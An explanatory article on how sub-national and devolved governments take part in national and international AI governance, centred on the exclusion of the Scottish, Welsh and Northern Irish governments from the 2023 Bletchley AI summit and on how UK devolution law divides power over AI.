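# Sub-national and devolved governments in national AI governance and AI summits

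## Sub-national governments, AI summits and who gets invited

A sub-national government is a government below the level of the sovereign state that has its own elected institutions, such as a US state, a Canadian province, an Indian state or the Scottish Government. Cities are a separate subject. These governments run many of the schools, hospitals and police forces that now use artificial intelligence, and some have passed AI laws. But international talks on AI take place between sovereign states. The best known are the AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no place at Bletchley, while Québec attended the Paris summit in 2025. Whether a sub-national government can attend depends partly on law and partly on who decides the invitations.

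### Federation and devolution

The United States is a federation, meaning that its constitution divides power between the national government and the states, and neither can change that division alone. The Constitution lists Congress's powers, and the Tenth Amendment leaves the rest to the states or the people. Changing this division normally takes a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and then ratification by three-quarters of the states, so any thirteen states can block a change.

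In the United Kingdom, devolved governments hold powers that the central parliament granted and can legally take back. The UK Parliament created the present institutions in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland by ordinary statutes in 1998. The Scotland Act lists reserved matters, including international relations, on which only the UK Parliament may change the law for Scotland. Broadly, everything else falls within the Scottish Parliament's legislative competence, its legal power to make law. But the Act also preserves the UK Parliament's power to make law for Scotland on any subject. Political convention, which courts cannot enforce, restrains Westminster from using that power over devolved subjects without consent.

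In practice the two systems look more alike than this suggests, since both leave unlisted subjects to the smaller government. A US state can also lose power without any change to the Constitution. Congress has very broad powers over commerce between states, and when it legislates within its powers, federal law can displace state law, which US lawyers call preemption. Federation protects a state's existence and constitutional standing much better than it protects any particular state law on AI.

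### Why the sovereign state signs, and who answers for a breach

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, every state can conclude treaties, and none may use its internal law to justify failing to carry one out. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility treat the conduct of any state organ as an act of the state, whether the organ belongs to the central government or to a territorial unit.

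The LaGrand case illustrates the rule. A treaty binding the United States required officials in Arizona to tell two German brothers facing murder charges that they could contact their consulate, but the officials failed to do so. Arizona executed both men in 1999, the second after the International Court of Justice had ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent it. Germany sued the United States, not Arizona, and in 2001 the court found the United States in breach. In its 1999 order, the court had already said that Arizona's governor was obliged to act in line with the country's international undertakings.

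Without such a rule, a central government could make a promise abroad and then blame its provinces if the promise went unmet. Because the rule makes central governments liable, it also gives them a reason to negotiate alone. Sub-national governments complain that they may then have to carry out promises they had no part in making.

International law largely leaves it to national constitutions to decide whether a province can sign treaties. The German, Swiss and Belgian constitutions let regional governments conclude some treaties, while the US Constitution bars the states from making any. The International Law Commission's draft of the Vienna Convention had a clause acknowledging that members of a federation might have the capacity to make treaties. The negotiating countries deleted it in 1969 after strong opposition from Canada, which was then in dispute with Québec over the province's role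 abroad.

### The summits so far

- Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023. The UK government invited "key countries" and organisations working on the most powerful models, according to techUK's *Government reveals AI Safety Summit Ambitions*, a notice from the British technology trade body. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and the countries present backed a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.
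- Seoul, 21–22 May 2024. South Korea and the UK hosted jointly. Ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day, by the count in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).
- Paris, 10–11 February 2025. France organised the summit, with India as co-chair, and invited almost 1,000 leaders, companies and groups, according to the news agency report in Firstpost's *Modi, Macron, Musk & Trump* (2025). It produced a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which the United States and the UK declined to sign.
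- New Delhi, 16–20 February 2026. Foreign leaders came at the invitation of Prime Minister Narendra Modi, as the High Commission of India, Colombo's *World Leaders at the India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) put it. The result was the New Delhi Declaration, together with two voluntary commitments from AI companies: to publish aggregate data on how people use their systems, and to test those systems in more languages.
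- Geneva, 21–22 June 2027. Switzerland is the next host. Two federal departments are organising the meeting, according to the Swiss government's *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026). The United Arab Emirates is due to follow in 2028.

None of the four declarations is binding, so a government that ignores one may face political consequences but does not breach a treaty. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, the international lawyer Rachovitsa describes the Bletchley text as a political commitment and notes that states have valued the informality of the summit series. In the New Delhi text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the drafters attached the word "voluntary" to an initiative under each of the seven headings.

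This matters for sub-national governments because the summit's host, not the rule about who can conclude treaties, decides who can attend and who can sign the declaration.

### What the guest lists show

The official attendee list for Bletchley, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 27 foreign governments, all of them national, and seven multilateral organisations, along with about forty companies and industry bodies and more than forty universities, research institutes and civil society groups. It includes the Quebec AI institute Mila, the Université de Montréal and the University of California, Berkeley, but not the governments of Quebec or California.

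The organisers in Paris went further and let private bodies endorse the text. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, a briefing from a Washington think tank, counts 61 countries and regional blocs among the signatories. But the list attached to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) also includes Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Sciences Po, a university in Paris, and BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups. It includes no sub-national government. Neither does the latest official list of endorsers in New Delhi, which consists of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Statehood was therefore not a condition of signing in Paris, and there is no obvious legal reason why a software company could endorse the Paris statement and a province could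 not.

A note at the end of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) extends the word "countries" to "international organisations acting in accordance with their legislative or executive competences". This allowed the EU, a body above the state, to be included on the basis of its legal powers. The declaration makes no matching provision for bodies below the state, though many of them also have such powers. It names nations, international forums, companies, civil society and academia as having a part to play in AI safety, but not sub-national governments. Yet its opening lists housing, education, health and justice among the fields where AI is already in use, and in many countries sub-national governments are responsible for much of that work.

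The omission may not have been deliberate, as the drafters may have assumed that "nations" covered everyone inside them. The UK had also defined the summit's subject narrowly. In an introduction to the event, part of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), officials said that they would focus on the misuse of frontier AI and the loss of control over it, and that existing international and domestic processes were better suited to dealing with bias, misinformation and job losses. They wanted a "small and focused discussion" of around 100 people, but about 150 came, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

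A foreign host also risks a diplomatic dispute if it invites a province without going through the province's central government. In 1968 Gabon invited Québec directly to a conference of education ministers in Libreville, and Canada suspended diplomatic relations with Gabon over it. This risk does not arise when the host is the sub-national government's own central government, as the UK was for Scotland in 2023 and India was for its states in 2026, because the guest list is then a domestic decision, even though other countries see it.

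### Five forms of participation

Sub-national governments can take part in very different ways, and a government that asks for one form of participation may get another. The examples below come from settings outside the AI summits that have a longer history of sub-national participation.

| Form | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A seat of one's own | Speaking and signing under the government's own name | Québec and New Brunswick sit beside Canada in the Organisation internationale de la Francophonie, the association of French-speaking countries |
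| A place in the national delegation | Being in the room, and sometimes speaking, on a line agreed with the centre | Scottish ministers attended EU fisheries meetings within the UK delegation before Brexit |
| Formal consultation beforehand | Shaping the state's position without attending | The Swiss constitution obliges the federal government to consult the cantons on foreign-policy decisions that affect their powers |
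| A place at side events or exhibitions | Meeting delegates and showing work, with no part in the text | Governor Jerry Brown of California appeared in 2017 at a pavilion that US states, cities and companies ran beside the UN climate conference in Bonn |
| Direct dealings with foreign governments | Separate arrangements, usually non-binding | California signed a memorandum on climate cooperation with China's National Development and Reform Commission in 2013 |

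According to the published lists, no sub-national government has yet endorsed a summit declaration in its own right. Each central government chooses the delegation that speaks for its country, but the lists name countries rather than delegates, so they would not show whether a delegation included a provincial minister.

Summit organisers have mostly consulted groups other than sub-national governments. Before Bletchley, the UK government held four official preparatory events, with the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK and the Alan Turing Institute. For Paris, a steering committee of some 30 countries and international institutions advised the organisers, and more than 800 participants from business, research and non-governmental organisations joined contact groups, according to the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025). Switzerland plans a series of preparatory meetings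 called Road to Geneva, open to "governments, businesses, researchers and civil society", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). "Governments" could include cantons, but it is less clear whether the constitutional duty to consult them applies to a non-binding declaration.

Side events are the easiest form of participation to obtain, but also the furthest from the drafting. About a hundred took place around the Paris summit. CSIS observed that while companies and investors looked for business in Paris, the other stakeholders seemed to be having an "entirely separate, although very lively, summit".

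Political scientists call the dealings of sub-national governments with foreign governments and international bodies paradiplomacy. The historian Rohan Butler used the word in 1961 for unofficial diplomacy conducted alongside regular diplomacy. The federalism scholars Panayotis Soldatos and Ivo Duchacek gave it its present meaning in the 1980s, taking "para" to mean "parallel". John Kincaid, also a scholar of federalism, proposed "constituent diplomacy" instead in 1990, partly because "paradiplomacy" makes what a state or province does abroad sound inferior to what the central government does. Of the five forms in the table, only consultation beforehand falls outside the term, because it takes place entirely within the country.

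### A voice abroad and the power to legislate at home

A sub-national government that complains of exclusion from AI governance may want a voice in international talks, or it may want to keep its power to make AI law at home. Politicians often conflate the two, but a government can have one without the other. California had no seat at the Bletchley summit but still enacted its own law on frontier AI developers in 2025. A province could also attend every summit and still lose its power to legislate on AI to its national parliament.

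Constitutions differ sharply on whether signing a binding treaty lets a national government legislate on matters otherwise left to its states or provinces. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the US Supreme Court upheld a federal law protecting migratory birds because it carried out a treaty, even though lower courts had struck down a similar law, passed before the treaty, as an intrusion on the states. A US treaty can therefore expand Congress's powers at the states' expense. In Canada's *Labour Conventions* case of 1937, by contrast, the Privy Council in London, then the country's highest court of appeal, held that the federal government could sign international agreements on working hours but could not legislate to carry them out, because the subject belonged to the provinces. A Canadian province that stays outside the negotiations therefore keeps its lawmaking power and can in practice leave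 a treaty unimplemented.

A summit declaration triggers neither rule because it creates no legal obligations. A treaty can trigger them, and in September 2024 the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation based in Strasbourg, opened one on AI for signature.

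## Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland at the 2023 Bletchley summit

The Scottish Government asked the UK government for talks about AI before the Bletchley summit was announced. On 1 June 2023 Richard Lochhead, Scotland's innovation minister, told the Scottish Parliament that the four nations of the UK should urgently hold their own AI summit. In a white paper that March, the UK government had set out principles for existing regulators to apply and had put off new legislation. Lochhead thought this too "hands off" and wanted a law, as Gilmour reported in *Innovation minister calls for urgent four nations summit on AI* (2023). The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, an independent official who oversees how the police use fingerprints, DNA and facial images, backed his call the next day in *Commissioner supports call for four nations summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

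A week later Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced that the UK would host a global summit on AI. On 18 June Lochhead wrote to Chloe Smith, who was standing in as technology secretary while Michelle Donelan was on maternity leave. His letter, *Artificial intelligence* (2023), proposed a "Four Nations AI Meeting" on regulation and deployment, at which the governments could also discuss their positions ahead of the summit. He offered to host it in Edinburgh or to travel. At this stage he wanted the UK government to hear from the devolved governments before it spoke for the whole country, and he did not ask for a place at the summit itself.

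The UK government responded through a spokesperson, who told The Herald, a Glasgow newspaper, that it was "already working extensively with devolved administrations" on AI regulation. The spokesperson did not explicitly refuse the meeting, but it does not seem to have taken place. The UK Government's *Intergovernmental Relations Annual Report 2023* (2024) lists 210 ministerial meetings with the devolved governments that year and mentions AI only once, in a passage about education ministers discussing technology in schools. The report is a summary, so it could have omitted a single meeting.

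Lochhead told The Herald that the Scottish Parliament had "limited powers over the key regulatory levers", and he made the same point in *Scotland's innovation minister calls for four nation summit on AI*, an article in the Scottish technology publication FutureScot. These limits were the reason for his request, since the Scottish Government could not write most of the rules itself and had to influence the UK Government instead.

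### The refusal of 3 October

In a written statement to Parliament on 19 September, UK ministers said they intended to bring "key countries, as well as leading technology organisations, academia and civil society" to Bletchley (Hansard, 2023), a list that did not cover the devolved governments. Scottish officials were emailing about the summit that month. By the autumn, the Scottish Government's request had grown from consultation beforehand to a place at the event. Lochhead later said it had sought that place together with the other devolved governments.

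On 3 October, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) replied in writing that a restricted attendee list left no room for devolved ministers. It offered them a pre-summit event and a call with Donelan, who was by then back in her post.

The emails became public only because someone requested them from the Scottish Government. It received the request on 7 November, five days after the summit closed, and published 188 pages in March 2024. *Correspondence relating to the UK Government's AI safety summit* states that the Scottish Government released "most of the information" but withheld some advice to ministers, some exchanges of views, and names and email addresses. The best-known account of the emails is in The National, a newspaper that supports Scottish independence and therefore had a political reason to present the episode as a snub from London. Reading the release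 itself avoids the newspaper's framing, but the release also comes from one side of the dispute and omits some of that side's internal advice, so records from the UK side are the better check.

DSIT's (2024) log of ministers' meetings confirms that the pre-summit event took place. It lists Donelan at a roundtable on frontier AI safety on 17 October, held jointly with techUK, followed by about 130 names, most of them companies. The names include Lochhead (by his job title), the Welsh Government's chief digital officer and the permanent secretary (the most senior civil servant) of Northern Ireland's economy department. Northern Ireland had no minister to send because its Executive did not function from February 2022 until February 2024.

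So the devolved governments were heard to some extent, but only as three names on a list longer than the summit's own. Some companies had more direct access. According to the same log, Donelan had separate meetings about the summit with DeepMind and OpenAI on 9 October, and with Hugging Face and Cohere on 18 October. The log has no separate entry for a call with Lochhead, but that proves little because departments keep these logs mainly to disclose contacts with outside interests.

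Scottish and Welsh officials did not send a joint protest, possibly in part because the offer of a call gave each government a chance to object to Donelan directly. Lochhead's later letter suggests that all three did so. A joint letter would probably have achieved little more, as the UK government had already fixed its list and the summit was four weeks away. Both reasons are inferences from the sequence of events.

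### Lochhead's letter and his meeting with Donelan

On 1 November, as delegates arrived at Bletchley Park, newspapers were quoting a letter from Lochhead to Donelan. He wrote that he, like his Welsh and Northern Irish colleagues, had reiterated his disappointment that the UK's nations had not been invited. According to The Herald, he accepted that AI regulation was a reserved matter but argued that it would affect "many devolved policy areas" and would probably "force implementation onto Scottish agencies". DSIT did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

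In a public statement the same day, which Kennedy carried in full in *Innovation Minister Comments on AI Safety Summit*, Lochhead also criticised the agenda, saying the summit had "a narrow focus" on long-term threats and doomsday scenarios and neglected AI's possible benefits and nearer risks such as misinformation. He welcomed Donelan's promise to engage closely with the Scottish Government in future and said he hoped this would happen.

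Donelan had made that promise at a separate meeting, which the law firm Burness Paull (2023) dated to 1 November, the first day of the summit. Donelan told the Commons that it was "just days before the summit". Her account fits better with Lochhead's letter, which already welcomed her assurances when The Herald quoted it as the summit opened. The meeting may well have been the call that DSIT had offered on 3 October.

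### The Commons exchange of 9 November

Donelan reported on the summit to the House of Commons a week after it closed, and two Scottish National Party (SNP) members challenged her over the devolved governments (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). Richard Thomson said that the UK government "seemed to actively take steps to exclude" them, and asked for an assurance that it would not do so in future national and international discussions. Donelan did not give the assurance, but replied that she had met her Scottish and Welsh counterparts before the summit, that "AI is not a devolved matter" and that the UK government had represented the people of Scotland.

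Later in the session, Deidre Brock said she did not "buy the Secretary of State's excuses". She described her Edinburgh constituency as "bursting" with financial technology and cyber-security firms. Donelan repeated her answer and added that both she and the Prime Minister had represented Scotland.

No one spoke up for Wales or Northern Ireland by name. Two Labour members from Cardiff took part, but Stephen Doughty asked about hostile states using AI as a weapon, and Kevin Brennan asked why Donelan had left out the creative industries. She replied to Brennan that the summit lasted two days and focused on frontier AI, so "not everybody could be engaged and attend". DSIT had given the devolved governments a similar explanation on 3 October. When Donelan explained those governments' absence to the Commons, though, she cited who had responsibility for AI and who spoke for Scotland, not lack of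 space.

The change matters because it affects whether devolved ministers could claim a place at later summits. A shortage of places might ease at a larger summit or one with a different agenda. But if only the UK government speaks on AI, no devolved minister has a claim to a place at any summit.

### What the devolved governments argued

Lochhead made most of the public case, and some parts of it are stronger than others. He pointed out that Scotland's AI strategy was older than the UK's, but both were published in 2021, only about six months apart. A strategy's date is also weak evidence of what a minister would have contributed to a discussion of frontier models.

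He had better evidence for Scotland's strength in research. In his June letter he singled out the University of Edinburgh, and Donelan more or less conceded the point on 9 November, when she told MPs that the government had allocated a £900 million programme for a very powerful "exascale" computer to Edinburgh. But this is mainly an argument for inviting the university itself. The organisers listed no university in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, although the Alan Turing Institute, of which Edinburgh is a founding member, did have a place.

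The strongest argument for including Scotland concerns devolved services. Hospitals, schools and police forces in Scotland answer to Scottish ministers, who would have to put any UK rules on AI into practice there. Lochhead could argue this while accepting that the UK government makes the rules, so Donelan's answer that AI is not devolved does not rebut it. But the summit was not going to decide how Scottish hospitals use AI, and its declaration was not binding. Lochhead described a need to be consulted on UK regulation, which is a better argument for the four-nations meeting he had asked for in June than for a place at Bletchley.

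Scotland's separate laws are another argument for including the devolved governments in the summit. Scotland has its own courts, criminal law and biometrics commissioner, who oversees one of the fields where the police are most likely to use AI. Thomson told the Commons that the UK's claim to lead the world in AI rested on legal, ethical, regulatory and technical work in every part of the country. The devolved governments could also cite precedent, since their ministers had joined UK delegations at international meetings on other subjects.

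Lochhead's complaint that the agenda was too narrow weakens his case for attending. If the summit was only about the catastrophic risks of a few very powerful models, a minister responsible for small business, tourism and innovation had less reason to be there. His criticism makes more sense as an argument that the UK government had chosen the wrong subject, and might have chosen a broader one if it had consulted the devolved governments.

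### Whether there was room

As of the day before the summit, the UK government's official list had 120 names besides the host, and only 34 were national governments or multilateral organisations.

Each entry on the participant list is an organisation and could represent more than one person. The organisers had already let the meeting grow to about 150 people, 50 per cent more than they had planned. Adding two devolved ministers and a Northern Irish civil servant would have increased attendance by 2 per cent.

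The organisers also found room for overlapping institutions. The list includes the University of Oxford and, separately, two of its departments, the Blavatnik School of Government and the Oxford Internet Institute. Google and Google DeepMind have an entry each. The organisers also had room for Ben Everitt, the Conservative MP for Milton Keynes North, who was not a minister, though he may have attended only part of the summit. He told the Commons that it had been "a great pleasure to join" the Prime Minister and world leaders there.

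Almost any group the organisers left out could have argued that it would add only two or three people, but admitting them all would have made the summit a very different meeting. The creative industries also wanted places, and the week before the summit Labour's technology spokesperson, Alex Davies-Jones, complained to PoliticsHome that the government was keeping the party "in the dark". These complaints also count against the idea that ministers singled out the SNP government for exclusion. The Labour government in Cardiff and the civil service, which was running Northern Ireland without ministers, were also left out.

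A limit on numbers forces organisers to rank the candidates, but it cannot explain why they ranked the devolved governments below all 120 others.

### A global meeting about frontier AI

Of the 46 academic and civil society bodies on the list, 13 are British, including Liverpool John Moores University and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a UK public body, so the organisers did not object to domestic participants as such. This weakens one possible explanation, that the summit was international and relations between London and Edinburgh are a domestic matter, though Matt Clifford, one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit, did write beforehand of a "truly global conversation".

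The summit's focus on frontier AI explains more about why Scotland and the other devolved governments were missing from the list of participants. The companies on the list build or test advanced models, and many of the institutes study them. Devolved governments do neither, but they have experience of running public services. The organisers do not seem to have been looking for that experience from anyone, since the list has no hospital, school authority or police force from any country, and the National Health Service in England was missing too.

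Yet the discussions were broader than the label "frontier AI" suggests. Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, described them to MPs in evidence published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Clifford said that the agenda had included the risks of building AI into society, such as bias and discrimination. Staff of the new AI Safety Institute showed delegates that a model gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class. This is a problem for the devolved governments in Scotland and Wales, which run schools and careers services.

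Clifford's evidence also shows that only one part of the summit was limited to countries. He said the organisers decided early on to make the first day "broad and inclusive", and companies, academics and campaigners took part alongside governments. The second day had a separate invitation list and was split into two sessions. Sunak chaired one on security and model testing with like-minded countries and nine AI developers. Donelan chaired the other, where ministers from all 28 countries met at what Clifford called "country-only level".

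A rule that only national governments may attend would justify leaving Lochhead out of Donelan's session on the second day, but not out of the first day, when most of the organisations taking part were not governments.

### Scotland as represented by the UK

Donelan's own explanation had two parts, that AI is not devolved and that the UK had already represented Scotland. The second cannot have been a general rule at Bletchley. France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain all attended, and so did the European Commission, so the citizens of six countries had two sets of representatives there. The first part does separate the cases. The EU was close to passing an AI law of its own, whereas Lochhead had accepted that AI regulation was for Westminster. (The legal position is less tidy than either minister implied.)

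The two parts make a coherent case. If places are scarce and the UK already speaks for Scotland, giving one to a Scottish minister gives the same people a second voice while others have none. The UK government probably thought that it already represented the devolved governments and, with a short list, saw no reason to make an exception. Lack of space explains the refusal only in combination with that view, and the view was the main reason, since the organisers let the meeting grow well past its planned size.

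A devolved minister could still have sat in the UK's own team without appearing on the list of outside governments, and without Scotland seeming to claim the status of a country at the summit. Lochhead spoke of making a "direct contribution", so it is unclear whether a place in the UK team would have satisfied him. Giving the devolved governments separate seats might also have raised questions about other countries' sub-national governments, since Canada came without Québec and the United States without California.

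The claim to represent Scotland also depends on having asked the Scottish Government what it wanted. The UK and devolved governments have had a formal structure for such discussions since January 2022, but there is little sign that they used it for the summit. One of its main committees met on 19 October, two weeks before Bletchley. Bosse (2024), a researcher at the Scottish Parliament, records in *Intergovernmental activity update Q4 2023* that the ministers discussed smoking and a ban on XL Bully dogs. The UK Government's annual report also lists briefings on Israel and Gaza and on international development. Neither account mentions AI. The council that brings together the Prime Minister and the heads of the devolved governments did not meet in 2023–24, despite requests from the Welsh Government.

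The reserved status of a subject does not normally prevent consultation either. In the same annual report, the UK government describes sharing information with the devolved governments throughout its trade negotiations, "including on reserved policy". For the AI summit, the available records show the roundtable on 17 October and Donelan's conversations with her counterparts in the final days. By then, the guest list was settled and diplomats had presumably agreed most of the declaration.

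The 2022 structure included a planned group of ministers for science and research, where Donelan would naturally have been able to keep her promise of closer engagement. The group had never met by February 2024, according to *Two years into the reform of intergovernmental arrangements* (2024), a post on SPICe Spotlight, the blog of the Scottish Parliament's researchers. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, had told a committee of that parliament that the whole system was "quite patchy" and depended on how much individual UK ministers wanted to use it.

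## UK law on AI and foreign relations, and events since 2023

Michelle Donelan told MPs in November 2023 that AI was not devolved. Schedule 5 of the *Scotland Act 1998*, which lists the matters reserved to the UK Parliament, does not mention artificial intelligence, even in the version current to 10 August 2026. Any subject not on the list is devolved, so a minister who says an AI rule is reserved has to show that it falls under one of the listed subjects.

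### Where Schedule 5 covers AI

Many AI rules do fall under them. The second column below gives examples of AI rules that would probably count as reserved.

| Reserved subject | AI rules it would probably cover | Exceptions that leave Scotland some power |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Use of personal data to train or run a system | None listed |
| Product standards, safety and liability | Safety of AI built into machines or medical devices, and who pays when a product causes harm | Mainly food and farm products |
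| Consumer protection | Sale of chatbots and apps to the public, misleading advertising | Consumer advice and advocacy |
| Employment | Software that hires, monitors or dismisses staff | Agricultural wages |
| Equal opportunities | Discrimination by an algorithm | Extra duties on Scottish public bodies |
| Telecommunications and internet services | Online platforms, encryption | Some police surveillance powers |
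| Intellectual property | Copyright in training data | Plant varieties |

The entry on data protection shows how a list from 1998 can cover a later technology. It reserves the subject-matter of the Data Protection Act 1998 and of a 1995 EU directive, and a rule at the end of the schedule ties such references to the law as it stood when devolution began in 1999. The 1998 Act already gave people rights against significant decisions taken solely by automatic means, so if the Scottish Parliament created a similar right against AI systems, it would be legislating on a subject reserved to Westminster.

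The exception on equality lets the Scottish Parliament add to the Equality Act 2010, but not amend it, for the devolved functions of Scottish public bodies. The Parliament could probably require health boards and colleges to check their software for bias, but it could not impose the same duty on a private employer.

### Whether AI as a whole is reserved

The schedule does not include most public services. A summary of the devolution settlement in evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) lists health, social services, housing, and law and order as devolved. Schools are devolved too. Roughly, Westminster controls the terms on which companies sell AI in Scotland, while the Scottish Parliament controls much of how public bodies there use it. In *Scotland’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026-31*, a summary of student research for a Scottish lawyers' society, Gibson, Macfie and Tariq similarly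 conclude that Scotland can regulate AI in devolved areas, but that significant parts of the subject remain with Westminster.

Frontier AI is harder to classify because no reserved matter plainly covers a duty to test a general-purpose model before release. The UK government could rely on the reservations for product safety or internet services, although it is debatable whether a model used over the internet is a "product". For the gravest risks, it could rely on national security or the control of weapons of mass destruction, which are also reserved. A Scottish law on frontier developers would probably fail on one of these grounds, so Donelan had a reasonable case about frontier AI, the subject of her summit, but her answer was wrong about AI in general.

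The UK Parliament added Antarctica to the schedule of reserved matters in 2012, and later the regulation of subsidies that distort competition, but it has not added AI. Perhaps the existing entries are broad enough for its purposes, and a general reservation of AI would also cover the software used in Scottish hospitals and policing, unintentionally removing a good deal of devolved power.

UK ministers can also loosen the list, with the agreement of both parliaments. One recent addition to the schedule let the Scottish Parliament give Scottish ministers a power to identify substances and devices for assisted dying. This narrow exception applied only to a bill passed by 7 May 2026, and Scottish ministers needed the UK government's agreement before using the power. A similar exception for AI medical devices is legally possible, but the assisted dying exception suggests that the UK government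 would keep tight control over its terms.

### International relations

Paragraph 7 of Schedule 5 reserves relations with other countries and international organisations, along with the regulation of international trade. Two exceptions allow Scotland to observe and implement international obligations, and its ministers to assist UK ministers in international relations.

The official explanatory notes, *Part I, Paragraph 7*, give both exceptions a fairly wide meaning. Under the exception for assistance, Scottish ministers can help formulate, negotiate and implement UK policy where it touches on devolved matters, and can take part in negotiations "where appropriate". They may also talk to foreign governments and international bodies directly, as long as they do not claim to speak for the UK or commit it to anything.

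The reservation therefore left the UK government free to include Richard Lochhead in its team at Bletchley or to leave him out.

The exception for implementation gives the Scottish Government a responsibility as well as a power. If the UK ratifies a treaty with duties on AI in schools or courts, Scottish ministers are responsible for carrying out those duties in devolved areas. The Scottish Parliament can also go further than a treaty requires, as it did when it wrote the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child into Scots law. However, in 2021 the Supreme Court found that parts of its first bill to do so were outside its competence because they would have interfered with Westminster's power to make law for Scotland.

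### How Wales and Northern Ireland differ

Wales has had a list of reserved matters since 2018, and it is longer than Scotland's. Policing, criminal justice and the courts are reserved because England and Wales share a legal system. The Senedd, the Welsh parliament, could legislate on AI in Welsh hospitals and schools but not on facial recognition by Welsh police.

Northern Ireland has two categories of matters that are not fully devolved. "Excepted" matters, which include international relations, belong to Westminster. "Reserved" matters include internet services and data protection. Unlike the Scottish Parliament, the Northern Ireland Assembly can legislate on reserved matters, with the consent of the UK's Northern Ireland Secretary. Employment and equality law are fully devolved, so the Assembly has more power than the Scottish Parliament over hiring software and algorithmic discrimination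 in private firms.

### EU AI rules in Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland also follows a list of EU rules on goods under the Windsor Framework, a 2023 UK–EU arrangement that helps keep the border with Ireland open. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is not on that list, but parts of it affect laws that are.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Government Explanatory Memorandum* (July 2024) identified six articles of the EU AI Act that amend listed laws, in areas such as vehicle approval, marine equipment and railways. These articles require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when writing certain later rules. The department expected "limited (if any) impact".

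A 2026 change to EU law will have more effect. The EU moved its requirements for AI in machinery from the AI Act to its Machinery Regulation, which Northern Ireland does follow. According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), the Commission must now write detailed rules, applying from 2 August 2028, on matters such as data governance, technical documentation and human oversight. These rules will apply directly in Northern Ireland, whatever happens to the rest of the AI Act. They cover a machine only if its AI is a safety component and the machine already falls within certain categories for outside testing. The department thinks few machines currently qualify. A departmental assessment published by the Northern Ireland Assembly also found that only the machinery article of the 2026 regulation applies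 in Northern Ireland.

The EU wants more of its AI Act to apply in Northern Ireland. Kanishka Narayan, a junior UK technology minister, told Parliament in November 2025 that the EU had proposed applying it there "to a limited extent". By August 2026 the UK had not decided whether to agree.

UK ministers cannot normally agree to add a new EU act to the Windsor Framework unless the Assembly has voted for it with support from both unionists and nationalists. They can go ahead without the vote if they consider that the act would create no new regulatory border between Great Britain and Northern Ireland, or in exceptional circumstances. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) sets out this procedure in relation to a different EU law, on cyber security. For amendments to laws the Framework already lists, such as the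 machinery change, an Assembly committee scrutinises the text, and a minority of Assembly members can ask the UK government to stop the amendment. The committee wrote to UK ministers about the machinery rules on 6 August 2026, and the UK Government (2026) replied eleven days later.

These rights are stronger than any Scotland or Wales has over international AI measures. The Assembly got them because of Northern Ireland's border and history of conflict. They apply only to EU law, but they show that the UK can give a devolved legislature a statutory say in decisions on international obligations when it sees enough reason to.

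### A Scottish bill on AI in hospitals

Suppose that the Scottish Parliament considered a bill with these provisions:

- Health boards must keep a public register of their AI tools, and must test each tool on records from Scottish patients before using it.
- Patients may demand that a person review any decision about them made by AI alone.
- Companies may not sell AI diagnostic equipment to hospitals in Scotland until a new Scottish regulator has approved it.
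- Shops may not sell the public home devices that diagnose serious illness by AI without a doctor's involvement.

The first test is whether a provision is within legislative competence. It is outside if it "relates to" a reserved matter, which courts decide mainly by the provision's purpose, taking account of its effects. The register and the testing duty are about running the health service, so they should pass, although health boards would have to handle the records in line with UK data protection law. The right to human review would probably fail, because its subject is data protection. Westminster's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 already lets people ask for information about an automated decision that significantly affects them, and for a person to review it, as Gibson and colleagues note. Approval of diagnostic equipment would fail because it concerns product safety, which is reserved.

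The ban on home devices is the hardest case to predict. In 2012 a tobacco company argued in the Supreme Court that Scotland's ban on cigarette displays and vending machines related to consumer protection and product safety. It lost because the ban's purpose was to improve public health by reducing smoking. Scottish ministers could defend a ban on AI devices in the same way, perhaps by pointing to the cost of false alarms to the health service. But a ban on selling inaccurate devices looks more like a product safety rule than a ban on cigarette displays does, and the outcome would depend heavily on how the drafters described the harm.

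If the bill passed, UK or Scottish law officers would have four weeks to refer it to the Supreme Court on these points before it received royal assent.

The UK Parliament passed the UK Internal Market Act 2020 after Brexit to keep trade open between the four nations. Under its main principle, mutual recognition, a company that can lawfully sell a product in one part of the UK can generally sell it in the others without meeting their separate requirements. The Act does not make a Scottish law invalid, but it can leave the law applying to few products. The ban on home devices might survive in court but apply only to devices made in Scotland or imported directly into it, while shops continued to sell devices that had come through England. To avoid this, the Scottish Government would need UK ministers to exclude the ban from the Act. In 2023, UK ministers agreed to exclude Scotland's bottle deposit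 scheme only if it left out glass, and the Scottish Government postponed the scheme.

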